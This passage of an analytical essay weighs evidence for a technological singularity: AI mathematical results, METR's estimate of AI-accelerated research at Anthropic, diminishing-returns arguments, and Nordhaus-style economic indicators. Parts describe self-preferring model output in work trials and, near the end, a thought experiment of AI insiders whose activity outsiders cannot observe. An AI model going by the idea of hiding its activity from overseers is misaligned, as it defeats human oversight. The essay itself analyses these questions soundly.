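Mathematics provides the best evidence of superhuman ability. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable refuted the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in algebra. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

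Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so AI has passed the human level at finding proofs, but its performance is uneven. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

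These results have weakened part of Klainerman's reply. In October, he wrote that the importance of the announced breakthroughs depended first on whether the proofs were correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, but nearly half of the papers came with code that a computer can check, and the Riemann hypothesis has since been resolved. Klainerman also called it irresponsible of Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, to predict that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, but Tsimerman looks right about proofs.

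But his prediction also covered new conjectures and definitions, and Klainerman's objection still has force there. He contrasts Niels Abel, who proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, with Évariste Galois, who explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof but still use Galois's theory widely. A list of solved problems is much weaker evidence of work like Galois's than of work like Abel's.

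AI's results are less impressive outside mathematics. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. In September, Epoch estimated that the index usually rises by about 14 points a year. The index is useful for comparing models, but it has no threshold for superhuman ability.

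The Remote Labor Index comes closer to comparing AI with people. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 per cent for the new model. The score had risen more than sixteenfold, but the professional's work was still better on most projects.

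Epoch also tried models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

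The same trial supports Riemer and Peter's argument against treating intelligence as a single ladder. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored about the same on Epoch's index, but Epoch's graders gave Astra 65 per cent and Fable 82 per cent for real work. If we can't reliably rank two language models by a single score, we can hardly use one to compare a language model with a person.

A system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove but can't write an acceptable research report is not yet a superintelligence. An article on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, nevertheless calls superintelligence "certainly here" because people's remaining advantages tend to vanish almost as soon as anyone identifies them. That is a reason to expect superintelligence soon, but it hasn't arrived while people still have such advantages.

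### How much AI research AI does

A singularity driven by self-improvement could begin before machines are better than people at everything, so the share of AI research that AI performs matters more than any general score. That share rose quickly in 2026. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research institute GovAI, gives figures from the two leading companies. In August, AI systems completed 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

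These figures weaken Riemer and Peter's point about human involvement. People still decide to start a training run, but AI now supplies some of the ideas and code that make the next model better.

The share of work does not show how much faster progress has become. To find out, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this.

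The measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

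METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, so if that guess is right, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. AI would then account for a little under two-fifths of the present rate of progress, and people and their growing stock of computers for the rest.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

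By the definition given at the start, however, an intelligence explosion is under way once AI contributes substantially to designing better successors. Two-fifths is substantial, so by that loose standard the process began between late 2025, when METR thinks other causes still played a large part, and the autumn of 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

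Whether the process will turn into an explosion is a separate question. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in September that automating AI research could trigger one. Mowshowitz (2026) is more definite, saying in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent it.

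### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such extrapolations assume too much. He does not deny that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds a mouse's.

His central argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Someone who fishes a pond without putting anything back catches the easiest fish first, so each later catch takes longer. Research seems to work the same way. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so companies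 had to spend far more on research to keep up that pace.

An obvious reply is that AI researchers would be better than human ones. Thorstad answers that new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. Better researchers may find ideas faster, but they also use up the easy ones sooner.

Bottlenecks are his second main concern. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. By the same arithmetic, if AI instantly did Anthropic's 26 per cent of the work and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. Clark's figures are also consistent with bottlenecks. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, but METR estimates that their models improve only about twice as fast.

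Several writers have made similar arguments about the AI of 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) sets out both sides. In September, the technologist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI could automate only short stretches of the research process, that each gain would require exponentially more money and computing power, and that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it cost more than the last.

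Naam's claim that progress was not accelerating now looks weak. Within six weeks, METR's assessment contradicted it, and so did Garicano and Imas, who share his scepticism about an explosion. His point about cost has held up better.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times, and that AI research meets both conditions. He adds that today's systems already work about ten times as fast as people. His argument is convincing for tasks with a numerical result, such as making a program run faster, but less so for choosing which experiment to run or noticing which finding matters. Epoch found the models weak at these kinds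 of judgement.

Thorstad's general argument has held up better over the year than Naam's forecast. He concedes that diminishing returns may not stop a process that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and a doubling of pace at one company is no more than that. He criticised Chalmers for relying on a single moment in the history of computing, Alan Turing's early work, as evidence that better designers build proportionately better machines. METR's figure is also a local observation, made while new methods may still be yielding easy gains. But when Thorstad wrote, rapid growth was only a prediction. He placed the burden of proof on those who predicted it, and they now have some evidence.

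### The elasticity test

Diminishing returns do not by themselves prevent an explosion. What matters is whether the growing ability of the researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn this into a test. In its simplest form, capability I improves at the speed

dI/dt = a × I^p

where a is a constant and p is an elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. As with the exponent φ in the growth models that Sandberg surveys, capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if p stays above 1. It then takes a time

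T = I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I₀ is the capability at the start.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and a is 0.5 per year. With an elasticity of 1.5, T is 1/(0.5 × 0.5), or four years. The table compares this case with two lower elasticities.

| Years from the start | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
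| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

The three processes look similar at first, although they end very differently. After one year, the runaway process is only 14 per cent ahead of the slowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. METR's evidence of faster progress covers only about one year, so it may not show which process is under way.

Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p by plotting the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability. The slope of the line is the elasticity, p. For example, if the speed rises 2.8-fold each time capability doubles, p is about 1.5.

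The answer depends on how one measures capability. An index that rises by 14 points every year grows at the same speed at every level, so its elasticity is 0. But if every 14 points stand for a doubling of some underlying ability, that ability doubles every year and its elasticity is 1. Jafari and colleagues maintain that their estimate holds under any rescaling of the individual scores that preserves their order. The example shows that this can't be right in general, although they do list the choice of metric among their limitations. Riemer and Peter's doubt about a single scale of intelligence therefore affects the mathematics as well as the philosophy.

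The index rose steadily on a logarithmic scale until October 2025, which means an elasticity of about 1. METR estimates that the pace has since nearly doubled, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1. But more staff or a one-off improvement in method could have the same effect, and a single change of pace can't show whether the next gain in ability will raise the pace again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

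To produce a runaway, the elasticity would also have to stay above 1. Jafari and colleagues derive limits on improvement from a facility's power supply, cooling and memory, and show that a tight enough limit rules out a runaway however capable the software becomes. In their model, a government could therefore stop the process by capping power, even after improvement had begun to accelerate.

### Forecasts that fell short

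A singularity in Vinge's sense would also make the future harder to foresee, and there are enough recorded forecasts about AI to test this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he had predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

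These errors are large for such a short period, and the superforecasters' errors are especially striking, since they had predicted other things well. But nearly all the errors were underestimates. If the future had become unknowable, forecasts would probably miss in both directions. Consistent underestimates suggest a bias that people can correct by expecting faster progress.

Todd found that AI company leaders' forecasts had been only slightly too optimistic. In June 2025, Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and the mathematical results of 2026 support his forecast. A successful forecast a year ahead is evidence that the horizon beyond which we can't predict is more than a year away.

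The horizon beyond which people can't predict AI may still have moved closer. Altman said in December 2026 that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. He said that as models become much smarter than people, it is hard to have a strong intuition about what they can do or how quickly. Todd's scores don't show whether he is right, because they cover only half that length of time and include no comparison with how well people forecast AI a decade earlier.

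## Does the economy show signs of a singularity?

AI could speed up its own development for years before it changed what factories, hospitals and shops produce. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for a singularity in that output, using the national accounts. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) described a boundary beyond which improvements in computing and AI would make economic growth accelerate sharply. In a later revision, he set the boundary at growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles an economy in less than four years. An economic singularity is a narrower claim than Altman's or Musk's, but it can be tested with official statistics.

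### When information can replace labour

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, according to the revised version of Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). If computing power alone set the pace of growth, a singularity would have arrived decades ago. But production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods, such as food, that computing can't replace.

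The outcome depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace these slower-growing inputs, which Nordhaus groups together as labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. The elasticity is above one if firms respond by raising capital per worker by more than 1 per cent, and below one if they raise it by less.

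A standard formula shows the difference:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is information capital adjusted for quality, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. In the table, labour stays at 1 while capital increases.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Capital's share of income | Output, σ = 2 | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 20% | 2.25 | 67% |
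| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30.25 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.01% | 2,550 | 99% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ten thousand times as much capital only doubles output, because labour is scarce and machines are a poor replacement for it. Capital becomes so abundant that it earns almost nothing. With an elasticity of 2, output keeps rising and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and capital's share stays at 50 per cent.

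Growth accelerates in the elastic case because the economy produces its own capital. When capital is 100, adding 10 per cent more raises output by about 9 per cent if the elasticity is 2, but by only 0.1 per cent if it is 0.5. The extra output pays for more capital, which is also more productive than earlier capital. Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passed 20 per cent a year about when capital's share passed 80 per cent, and it exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. In this model, output is always finite, but its growth rate rises without limit.

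Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. In the simulation, workers' share shrinks towards zero, but total income grows so fast that wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could accelerate growth by spending more of their money on goods that improve quickly. In American data on 89 kinds of consumption from 1929 to 2012, he found a slight shift away from such goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Even a strong shift towards information goods would only raise growth to the rate of the information sector, so runaway growth would have to come from production.

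### The six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from the production side of his model and applied them to the United States.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | Result in the 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above one | Ambiguous, close to one |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative, with a peak in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive, but about 100 years away |
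| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Productivity gains that statistics miss | Faster growth in industries that use information technology | Negative |

He concluded in 2015 that the singularity was "not near", and repeated this when a journal published the paper in 2021. Both conclusions came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't account for what has happened since.

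The dates in the table are the weakest part of Nordhaus's analysis. He got them by extending recent trends. Capital's share, for example, was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100. He admitted that the exercise was primitive, and a steady trend is a poor guide to a process that is supposed to accelerate.

The timing depends far more on the elasticity. About 47 per cent of the output of American nonfarm businesses now goes to something other than labour. In the formula above, quality-adjusted capital per worker would have to grow about 1,760-fold for that share to reach 80 per cent if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 20-fold if it is 2. Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish the real elasticity from one, so his model can't give a useful date.

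*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) derives a singularity without assuming an elasticity above one. In its model, work consists of many tasks, and performing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. Different tasks may be poor substitutes for one another, but a good enough machine can fully replace the worker within any single task. As data builds up, capital takes over nearly all the tasks. Output Y is then roughly A × K, where K is the stock of capital and A is its productivity. More output produces more data, so A rises with some power ω of output. If people reinvest a fixed part of output, the growth rate is roughly proportional to Y^ω, as in Roodman's equation, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Data alone isn't enough, because with a fixed stock of capital, automation eventually slows and people keep a long tail of tasks. Wages also stagnate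 in the long run, whereas in Nordhaus's model they soar. The result depends on whether a machine can learn any task given enough data. But if that is right, economists could measure an elasticity below one for years in an economy that was heading for a singularity.

### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) takes up Nordhaus's tests again in a regularly updated set of 12 American indicators, called the Transformation Tracker. It keeps his tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share, and drops the other three:

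- **Substitution between capital and labour**, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to produce and interpret.
- **Capital relative to output**, because it could move either way. Data centres may multiply before they raise output much, but in a true runaway each unit of capital would produce more and more, so the ratio would fall.
- **Unmeasured productivity gains**, because nobody publishes regular estimates. The Lab plans to add its own.

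The new indicators cover output growth, output per hour, real interest rates, energy use and electricity generation. Two others follow money down the supply chain. When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays for the manufacturer's staff and machines, and part goes to suppliers, who also have staff and machines. The Lab traces all these payments to calculate how much of each dollar goes to the owners of capital. If that share were 100 per cent, machines would be making machines with no human labour at any stage.

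To decide whether an indicator is unusual, the Lab compares it with simulated histories. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually from 1997, and measures how long departures from the trend tend to last. It then generates many artificial histories with the same properties and refits the trend to each, to allow for error in the original estimate. From each refitted trend, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had gone flat in 2010. Finally, it ranks the real figure, averaged over a year, among the simulated ones:

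- At or below the 20th percentile, the indicator counts as contradictory evidence.
- Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, it is neutral.
- From the 80th percentile up to the 95th, it is mild evidence.
- At the 95th percentile or above, it is strong evidence.

In the update of 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four mild and two strong.

| Neutral | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Real interest rates | Capital's share of income |
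| Total factor productivity growth | Information equipment as a share of all equipment | Software and research as a share of business capital |
| Output per hour | Software's share of software and research capital | |
| Capital's share of the electronics supply chain | Electricity generation | |
| Highest such share in any industry | | |
| Energy consumption | | |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The Lab found "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Its count for May, in *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), was seven neutral indicators, three mild and two strong, with one indicator having moved up.

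Six of the twelve indicators are above the 80th percentile, which is more than chance would normally produce. If the series were unrelated and had stayed flat since 2010, two or three would be that high on average. But the series overlap, since three of them measure information capital, and the label "strong" overstates what the method can show. Because the Lab holds each trend flat from 2010, it deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both of the strong indicators were already rising long before generative AI, and the Lab describes them as continuing their historical trends. They show that the economy is still moving in the direction Nordhaus described, but not that AI has made it move faster.

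### The figures for autumn 2026

US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly rates vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 per cent in the fourth. At 4.3 per cent a year, an economy takes more than 16 years to double, so even that rate is far from Nordhaus's threshold, and further still from the doubling in weeks that Hanson thought a new growth mode might bring.

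Part of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one later finds a profitable use for it.

Productivity is a better guide. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The revised release of 8 December, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raises the increase to 2.4 per cent, compared with an average of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle, but this is a return to the long-run average. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent over the year.

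The division of income has shifted further. Labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947.

Nordhaus's third test is for a low labour share, but AI is only one possible cause of this. He noted that economists did not properly understand the earlier rise in capital's share, and that some attributed much of it to housing or mismeasurement. Wages don't yet fit the later stages of his model, since real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year.

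Businesses outside farming used as many hours of work in the third quarter as in the second, although their output grew, according to BLS. Steady demand for labour, which people often cite as evidence against an AI transformation, is weak evidence because Nordhaus assumes in his model that everyone keeps working through the singularity. It does count against the idea that machines have already made human labour worthless.

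### Is AI paying its way?

In November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes an expert panel every five years, published its third report. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the 12 panellists concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". They found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although investment in chips and data centres had surpassed earlier booms. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main findings, including a warning that this investment is propping up parts of the American economy and raising fears of a bubble.

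Poor returns do not rule out a transformation. Many people who bought British railway shares in the 1840s lost money, but the railways still changed the country. The panel's finding about macroeconomic data matters more, and economists at the Federal Reserve broadly agree with it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that most of the recent pickup began before AI spread. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries account for most of the gains. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the overall improvement.

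The economist Alex Imas disagrees. He at first thought that the gains seen in studies of individual tasks were missing from the national figures, but after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote in March that signs of them had appeared (Imas, 2026, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). He may be right, since a small effect would be hard to separate from other causes. But if economists have to argue over whether the effect exists, it is not yet a singularity in Nordhaus's sense.

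Surveys of executives help to explain why the effect is small. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), more than 80 per cent said AI had made no measurable difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

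### How long can statistics lag?

People who believe a singularity has begun can reply that statistics always lag behind technology. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a remark that Fortune (2026) applies to AI. The gains from computers appeared in the statistics several years later. Syverson (2026) considers AI plausibly the newest general purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Past technologies of this kind sped up productivity growth.

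Electrification is the standard example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work. The economic historian Paul David, quoted in Rinehart's testimony to the US Senate (2026), called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". It was not complete until the 1940s, some sixty years after the first public power stations opened.

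Economic statistics may also miss some gains. When a chatbot gives free advice that someone would have paid for, GDP doesn't rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American users get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is only about half of one per cent of GDP, so even if all of it had appeared in a single year, it would have raised that year's growth by about half a percentage point.

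Nordhaus had another answer to the claim that statistics miss the gains. If computers were improving faster than the figures showed, the industries that buy them would seem to produce more from the same recorded inputs, so their measured productivity would jump. He found no such broad jump up to 2014. The fall in manufacturing productivity in 2026 suggests there still isn't one, at least in factories.

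The argument from lags can excuse any absence of evidence unless it sets a date by which effects should appear. If we allow the sixty years allowed for electricity, a singularity announced in 2025 might not show up in the figures until 2085. The Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom told Yicai that major technologies usually take more than ten years to have a substantial effect on the whole economy, and that steam, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no visible effect in their first five. Counting from ChatGPT's release, five years end in late 2027 and ten in late 2032. Flat figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence against a large effect later, but they would be strong evidence if they continued into the mid-2030s.

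The reason for the lag also counts against the claim that a singularity has already reached the economy. Electrification was slow because people had to redesign factories, raise money and learn new ways of working. If AI is slow to change the economy for the same reasons, humans still set the pace and the economy has not yet had a singularity. An intelligence explosion might still be under way inside a few laboratories, and Galor's threshold might be close.

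### Which figures should move first

Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues in *The AI Moment?* (2026) that because transformations take time, policymakers need to look for early indicators. Investment should rise first, since firms have to buy chips before they can use them. It has surged, and Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to push up overall inflation. Wachter and Wachter use investment data to estimate how much AI will add to growth, assuming that spending reveals what firms expect. But firms can be wrong, and investment also rises early in a bubble.

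Real interest rates should also rise early. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Nordhaus predicted that rates would instead fall to zero, but this fits badly with his own model, in which each unit of capital produces more every year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats rising rates as the sign to look for and found that rates were high, though not clearly outside their historical range. Government borrowing can also raise rates.

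Signs of a singularity should appear next in jobs that AI can do. In a large sample of American firms, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Other researchers think remote work may explain similar patterns. Among workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed.

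Productivity should then rise in the industries that use AI most, and later in the economy as a whole. Output growth and capital's share of income should change most at the end. The evidence so far roughly follows this order, with large changes in investment, small changes in some kinds of employment, and little change in the economy-wide totals. But an ordinary general purpose technology would produce the same sequence, so the order alone can't identify a singularity.

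The electronics supply chain offers a sharper test. If machines that build machines were driving a singularity, human labour should start to disappear from computer production before it disappears from most other industries, and capital's share of each dollar spent on electronics should rise towards 100 per cent. In July 2026 the Lab found that this share was flat or falling slightly.

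## Could a singularity have happened without anyone noticing?

Economic statistics record what people make, buy and earn, so they would not show a singularity that took place entirely inside a computer, one whose results an AI kept hidden, or one that happened before our world began. People have defended all three ideas, with varying degrees of care.

Vinge expected a singularity to be too spectacular for anyone to doubt. In an interview quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be ‘very obvious’* (2011), he made fun of claims that one had gone unnoticed, predicting that if none had come by 2070, believers would still say, "It happened and you never noticed it!"

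### When minds and their surroundings speed up together

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter was less sure that anyone would notice a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world, running on computers that keep improving. He calls these minds "insiders" and the biological people who take no part "outsiders".

What outsiders see depends on how the computers improve. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into increasingly efficient computers. At first, outsiders can record the insiders' activities and play them back slowly, though they fall further and further behind. Later, the recorders become too slow, and outsiders can measure only crude physical properties. The insiders also have reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow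 further compression. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

In an outward explosion, each computer stays as efficient as before, but the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. Everyone would notice this, because outsiders would have to compete with the insiders for materials and would probably lose. Outsiders could flee for a while, but the expansion would eventually overtake them.

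For insiders, Hutter goes through several cases:

- If computing power stays fixed, the virtual society still develops new inventions, fashions and art. Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible here, even if the insiders find better algorithms.
- If extra power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the insiders notice nothing, unless they can see the world outside.
- If extra power only adds more minds, no individual becomes faster or cleverer. The society may invent things faster, and might count as a more intelligent whole, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter doubts that this continues without limit.
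- If only the surroundings speed up, each mind gets more information per decision but has less time to think about it.
- If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation but receive fewer observations for the thinking they do.

A singularity could go unnoticed inside a virtual world if everything in it sped up equally. Suppose the whole virtual world starts to run a thousand times faster. An insider's thoughts, clock and neighbours all speed up by the same factor, so every measurement made inside gives the same result as before. An insider looking through a window onto the outside world would see one day last almost three years. If the speed-up followed a hyperbola, the insiders would live through an endless future before a fixed date outside, and would see the outside world slow to a halt.

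In this scenario, insiders experience no explosion, and outsiders see only noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all, and compares it to a tree falling in a forest with no one around to hear it.

The answer depends partly on how we measure intelligence, as Hutter shows with chess. If perfect play scores 1 and the best program's score rises steadily to that limit, there is no explosion. But if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − score), a score of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinite, even though the programs make the same moves. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.001 more than another plays only slightly better.

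Chalmers replied that people would be more likely to notice an explosion than Hutter thought. Even an inward explosion would probably affect the world outside. Insiders could probably compare themselves with some process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change how they thought as well as how fast. He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

If we were insiders, and human minds and machines had sped up while the solar system had not, people would have noticed that the Sun seemed to cross the sky more slowly and that everyone got more done between sunrise and sunset. If the entire universe had sped up together, human affairs would have kept to their earlier patterns, so there would have been no singularity by the definition used from the start. If we were outsiders, a large mass of computers would be running somewhere, using power and giving off heat,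 even if we mistook it for something else. Hutter's argument therefore supports the idea of an explosion that people see and misunderstand more than the idea of one that nobody sees.

### Crossing a horizon

People who think we have passed a point of no return often compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, as Altman did in 2025. A contributor to a 2025 thread on The Philosophy Forum wrote that the singularity had not yet occurred but that we had already crossed its "temporal event horizon".

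An astronaut could cross a black hole's horizon without noticing, but only if the black hole is large. Near a small one, gravity pulls so much harder on the astronaut's feet than on the head that it would tear the body apart before it reached the horizon. At the horizon of a very large one, the difference is tiny. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has the mass of about 6.5 billion suns. An astronaut could cross its horizon unharmed and would then reach the centre within about 28 hours.

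But the astronaut does notice the singularity, which is at the black hole's centre and is fatal. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that people could pass a point of no return without noticing, but not that they could miss the singularity itself. The astronaut can cross the horizon without noticing because it is empty space, whereas a technological singularity would consist of changes in the things around people, such as their work, machines and governments.

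Hutter thinks a singularity may already be unavoidable, depending on how much freedom one thinks people and societies have. He compares humanity to a spaceship just outside a black hole's horizon, the boundary past which no engine can help. The ship could escape in principle but lacks the propulsion. The comparison is imperfect because a society, unlike the ship, can decide to try harder. An astronaut who knows the black hole's mass can also calculate where the horizon is, but nobody can do that calculation for a society.

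In Hutter's case of equal speed-up, observers outside a virtual world would see its inhabitants speed up. This is the reverse of a fall into a black hole, where a distant observer sees the astronaut slow down and never quite cross the horizon, so a fall that is short for the astronaut takes forever in outside time.

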